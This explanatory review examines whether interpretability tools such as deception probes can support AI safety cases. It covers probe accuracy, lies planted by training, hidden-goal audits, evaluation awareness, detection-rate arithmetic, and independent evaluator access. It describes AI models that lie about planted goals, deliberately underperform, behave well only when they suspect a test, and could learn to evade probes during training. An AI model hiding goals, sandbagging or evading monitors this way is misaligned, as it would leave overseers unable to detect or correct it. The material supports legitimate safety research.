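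The probes could still be responding to other cues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe earlier work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. They tested an Apollo-style probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 on one set but only 0.374 on another, where it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activity therefore differs between honest and deceptive answers in each set, but much of that difference may be specific to the set, such as its topics or wording.

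### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models were trained to tell. They made 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some, for instance, act on a belief that the user is a woman but deny having any idea of the user's gender. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

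| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activity when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's leaning towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the fall comes from the alarm threshold. The Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it ranked answers better than chance, but the threshold had been set on ordinary chat and did not suit these answers. The Apollo probe did about as badly when the researchers only prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret, so training was not the only cause. It seems to detect this kind of lie poorly however the model acquires it. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version, so the training probably did cause its fall.

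Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on models from the same collection. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, and their most flexible probe reads many tokens and six layers at once. Their test also keeps probes from relying on words that give away a lie. It compares two models that deny having the same hidden goal, when only one of them has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the denials look alike, so a reader could not tell from the text which one is the lie. The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets.

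This is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond the text. But a much simpler method did about as well, so it is weaker evidence that anyone needs a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The probe scored only 0.63 on the eighth model, which had learned to do badly on mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked, in which case its denial was not a lie. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which gives their argument some support. But the probe's failure led the researchers to question the planted answer they were supposed to be testing it against.

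Training a model to show a behaviour does not guarantee that it holds the matching belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it without believing it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For their own models, they kept only conversations in which the written reasoning showed the belief. They also set indirect tasks, such as translating a user's remark into French, where the form of an adjective can depend on the speaker's gender. The better of their two Qwen versions used the planted gender 78 per cent of the time.

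These checks bring back some of the circularity that planting was meant to remove. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so the test includes only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues point out that this favours a detector that reads the model's reasoning. That detector scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

### Whether planted behaviour is easier to find

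Many researchers suspect that planted behaviour is easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow extra training leaves traces in a model's activity, and that simple tools can use these to identify what the training was about. An auditor may therefore be detecting the training data rather than the behaviour. Something like this happened in AuditBench with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the auditing agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. A tendency that developed gradually over months of varied training might not leave such traces.

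AuditBench also shows that an agent's success depends on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and only weakly trained not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest type, which had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is closer to a real case, or whether a real case would be harder than both. None of these projects trained models specifically to evade the detectors, and such training could make detection harder still.

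However, models with planted behaviour may be unfairly hard tests in some ways. If a model denies its behaviour only by reflex, a lie detector has nothing to detect, so a low score doesn't show that the detector is flawed. A model that pursued an objective across many situations might have to keep track of what it was hiding, which would give a probe more to detect.

The most direct evidence comes from a behaviour that no interpretability researcher planted. Language models developed in China often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 such questions from six models and had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort them. On every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe separated false answers from true ones with an AUC of at least 0.98, although the probes had been trained mostly on artificial lies.

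That is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one with matching denials. The researchers kept only answers that Claude rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful. Claude could also sort the answers by reading them, so their wording may have helped the probes. And the developers probably trained their models to answer this way on purpose, which makes the behaviour closer to a planted one than to an unintended goal.

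## Interpretability evidence in safety cases

Developers need an argument to get from an interpretability result, such as a probe with an AUC of 0.9, to a decision about whether to release a model. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can challenge it. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument about one particular setting.

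AI companies are still learning to write safety cases. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

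### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim about one system in one setting, such as "this model will not sabotage our research while our own engineers use it for coding over the next six months". If the developer later sells the same model to the public, it needs a new argument. The main claim is supported by narrower claims that should together imply it, and each of those is backed by evidence such as test results or training records. A good case also lists its assumptions and the objections its authors could not answer.

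A safety case about sabotage usually argues that the model could not do serious harm if it tried, that it is not inclined to try, or that other safeguards would stop it. People in the field call these capability, alignment and control claims. Interpretability evidence mostly supports alignment claims. It can also bear on capability, since a model that deliberately does badly on a test might show signs of this in its internal activity.

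The strength of a safety case depends partly on how its claims fit together. If two separate arguments support the same claim, one can still support it when the other fails. In a chain of premises, however, every premise has to hold. If there are five, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 59 per cent.

### "We looked inside and found no dangerous intent"

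Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect when a model is pursuing a goal that it hides from its users. The developer runs the probe on 10,000 conversations, gets no alarms, and concludes that the model has no dangerous hidden goal. This conclusion depends on a chain of five premises:

1. The reading means what the developer takes it to mean.
2. The activity behind the reading plays a part in what the model does.
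3. Both of these hold for this model in the setting where people will use it.
4. If the model had a dangerous hidden goal, the reading would have shown it.
5. Training has not taught the model to keep the reading clean.

The probe might respond to a topic or a writing style instead of a hidden goal, as deception probes did when they flagged fiction. The developer therefore needs examples where the usual signs of a hidden goal are misleading, such as a model that discusses deception honestly and another that hides a goal behind bland answers. The developer also needs null controls, such as unaltered models and random networks. An automatic label is not enough evidence of what the probe detects, since a feature labeled "coffee" responded to "coffin".

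Researchers test whether the activity is causally involved by intervening on it. In a model with a planted goal, removing the activity should make the model stop pursuing that goal, while removing a random direction of the same size should not.

There is more reason to expect a monitor for hidden goals to work in real cases if it detects activity the model needs to pursue the goal, rather than a side effect. A smoke alarm can rely on a side effect because fires nearly always produce smoke. But nobody has shown that hidden goals must produce any particular side effect, so one that appears in every test model may be missing from a real case.

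The developer should test the exact checkpoint it plans to deploy, on the long tasks and real documents it will handle. Results from a smaller or more open related model are weaker evidence, for the same reasons that made the rhyme-planning results hard to interpret. A threshold can also fail in a new setting, as the Apollo probe's did on trained lies. If a model recognises tests, even 10,000 test conversations may be a poor sample of what happens when it thinks the stakes are real. Comparing readings from tests with readings from actual use would help.

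A developer who argues that a model has no hidden goal because an interpretability tool found none needs a measured detection rate for the tool. An auditing game could provide one, as long as some of the models had no planted goal and the auditors did not know which. The developer should also consider whether a goal could be in the part of the model's activity that the tool leaves out. Attribution graphs contain error nodes, which represent activity the graph does not explain, and the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activity.

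A safety case that relies on a probe to detect an unwanted goal needs evidence that the network was not trained against the probe. If the developer penalises the probe's alarms during training, the network can reduce them by dropping the goal or by representing it in a way that the probe misses. The same thing can happen more slowly if staff keep adjusting the training data until the alarms stop. Training records can show whether anyone used the probe in either way. A separate team could also train a new probe on the finished model, or train a copy of the model to evade the old probe and measure how quickly detection falls.

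The developer's response to an alarm affects how strongly a later clean reading counts as evidence. If the developer discards the model and trains another from scratch, without using what the probe found, a clean reading on the new model is as strong evidence as it would have been on the first. If the developer keeps modifying the flagged model until the alarm stops, the clean reading may only show that the probe can no longer detect the problem.

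### How much a clean reading is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the detection rate matters so much. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 5 per cent, or 50, have a hidden goal. The method raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the other 950, which leaves 855 with a correct clean reading.

If the method catches 70 per cent of the hidden goals, it misses 15. There are then 870 clean readings, and 15 of them are wrong, so a model with a clean reading has about a 1.7 per cent chance of having a hidden goal. If the method catches only 30 per cent, it misses 35, and the chance is about 3.9 per cent. In general, with p as the starting probability, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate:

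P(hidden goal after a clean reading) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection rate | Hidden goals missed, out of 50 | All clean readings | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 900 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 35 | 890 | 3.9% |
| 70% | 15 | 870 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 1 | 856 | 0.1% |

A method with a detection rate of 10 per cent is worthless, because it raises an alarm just as often when there is no hidden goal. A method with a rate of 30 per cent is barely better. The starting probability of 5 per cent is also a guess. If it were 20 per cent, a clean reading from the method that catches 70 per cent of hidden goals would leave a 7.7 per cent chance that one is present.

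Alarms are also hard to interpret. The method that catches 70 per cent produces 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alarms are correct. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may start to dismiss later ones.

Developers are unlikely to know the detection rate precisely. Suppose a method finds the planted goal in all 30 test models. A method that misses 10 per cent of goals would still have about a 4 per cent chance of finding all 30. As a rule of thumb, after n trials with no misses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is 10 per cent for 30 trials. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a miss.

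Those trials also have to be independent, and thirty versions of one base model with the same planted goal might not be, because they could all share the same giveaway. Even 300 good trials would measure the detection rate only for planted goals, and AuditBench's success rates depended heavily on the planting method.

How much a second method helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it also catches 70 per cent of hidden goals and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of models without them. If the two methods' mistakes are independent, two clean readings reduce the chance of a hidden goal to about 0.6 per cent. If the methods always agree, the second reading adds nothing, and the chance stays at 1.7 per cent. Two probes trained on the same examples and reading the same layer are probably closer to always agreeing.

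### From sketches to risk reports

Anthropic gave interpretability a role in safety cases in an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models. It expected progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to support an "affirmative case" that models at ASL-4, a future risk level, would not try to undermine safety measures.

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three unofficial sketches of what an ASL-4 safety case might look like. A forum post, *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, lists their subjects as mechanistic interpretability, AI control and an analysis of the model's incentives, and quotes Grosse's admission that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

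A year later, Anthropic's staff made a safety case about real models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models, meaning actions contrary to what the developer intends, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The 60-page report covered nine routes to catastrophic harm. The summary adds that real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, and that the usual division into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models.

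Developers also report interpretability results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often recognised test scenarios as artificial, which might have been the only reason it behaved well. To test this, Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition and suppressed them by steering. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often.

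This was a good use of interpretability because the researchers tested a specific rival explanation for good behaviour by intervening on the model. The finding doesn't depend on assuming that whatever goes undetected is absent. It is still not conclusive, since steering can disturb a model in other ways, and suppressing a few directions may not remove all of its suspicion.

Anthropic's later system cards apply such tools more widely. The forum user cheema (2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In that model's audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant the tools' readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 per cent of transcripts,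 compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The 43 per cent figure does not measure how often awareness made the model behave better. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise accept, or it might only word its answer differently. The score also depends on a judge's opinion that the readouts and the choice are connected, which is weaker evidence of a causal role than the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5. A score of 1 means that awareness was absent from the readouts, but it may still have been present in the model.

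### The August 2026 Risk Report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a full argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. Among them are that models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. The third claim is the closest to "we found no dangerous intent". It holds that unknown severe misalignment of a pervasive kind, which would affect the model's behaviour across many situations, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

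| Basis of the argument | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on that basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Four moderate arguments can justify "very unlikely", but only if they do not share a weakness. For example, if Anthropic assessed earlier models with similar tools, a kind of misalignment that those tools miss would undermine both the first and last arguments.

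Interpretability results belong most naturally in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests. They therefore form only part of one of the four arguments for one of eight claims. This limits the damage if an interpretability method turns out to be wrong, but a good result also adds only modestly to the case.

Anthropic lists several limitations that could undermine the premises about deployment and silence. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, their properties may change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected.

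METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

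The verdict covers the whole argument about misalignment, of which interpretability is a small part, but it affects how much interpretability will have to contribute later. Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured mostly by what the models could not do, and that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. The case would then have to rely more on evidence about what models are inclined to do, which Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

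The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They judged Anthropic's argument, so their agreement does not confirm any particular measurement of a model's internals.

### Outsiders with inside access

An outsider who wants to check a measurement inside a closed model needs the developer's permission. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like" access for six METR staff, whom the company compares to resident bank examiners. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to study this unpublished material and share their evidence and conclusions.

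OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their developers' control. One of their questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

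Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see the raw written reasoning of a few models, along with transcripts and safety-case documents. The terms do not mention access to the models' activations, so the pilot may not test any interpretability claims. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff who take part.

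Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models directly. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the main audience for this work. To Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Contract work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

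The arrangements differ in what assessors can see and what they can publish:

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replicator | Any open-weight model, but no closed one | None set by a developer |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
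| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, transcripts and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | It plans to publish findings as the work progresses |

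Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see the findings that aren't made public.

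METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot assess for themselves because they have not seen it.

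METR could still disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Jacopin, an independent replicator, could publish every number from his rhyme experiments, along with the mistakes in his own code, and a reader who doubted him could run the experiments again. But he could not examine Haiku. An embedded team might be able to, given the right access, but readers would have to trust its account. Such an account is further from virtual witnessing than Boyle's reports were, because the developer can remove the details that would let readers picture the experiment. Embedded researchers could partly solve this by repeating a published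 finding on the closed model and releasing the numbers. This is not the stated aim of any of the four assignments at OpenAI.

Critics also say the access is too limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms do not meet that promise, though he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

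### How far to rely on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been among the most hopeful about interpretability. In an April 2025 essay, he looked forward to something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Models' growing ability to recognise tests strengthens his case, because someone who can observe only behaviour will struggle to tell whether a model behaves well generally or only when it detects signs of a test. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows how examining a model's internals can help.

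Barez and colleagues also argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle those failures. They list false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, among the risks of using interpretability for safety. In the 2026 auditing results, interpretability tools often did worse than text-only tools, which is well short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

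Neel Nanda took a middle position in a 2025 essay, "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He argued that interpretability alone will not give high confidence that an advanced model is honest, partly because the tools miss some of what the model does internally, and failing to find deception does not prove there is none. He did not expect behavioural tests to give that confidence either, and would use interpretability as one of several layers of protection. The calculation above supports this view, since a method that catches 70 per cent of hidden goals is well worth having, especially alongside another that makes different mistakes.

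Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are much more sceptical. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress a model's weights, which can take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any such explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

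Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in a specific task, but the components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that no finding has held up over time.

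That conclusion is too strong. Researchers have found induction heads in many models, and the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board held up under a better analysis. The argument about compression applies more to a complete explanation of a model than to a safety case, which may need the answer to only one question. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an interpretability check that finds no problem could still miss a hidden goal that shows itself only in rare circumstances.

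Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they prefer representation engineering. This approach studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty, without first working out the circuits. But a developer who used such a pattern to argue that a model has no dangerous intent would still have to defend all five premises.
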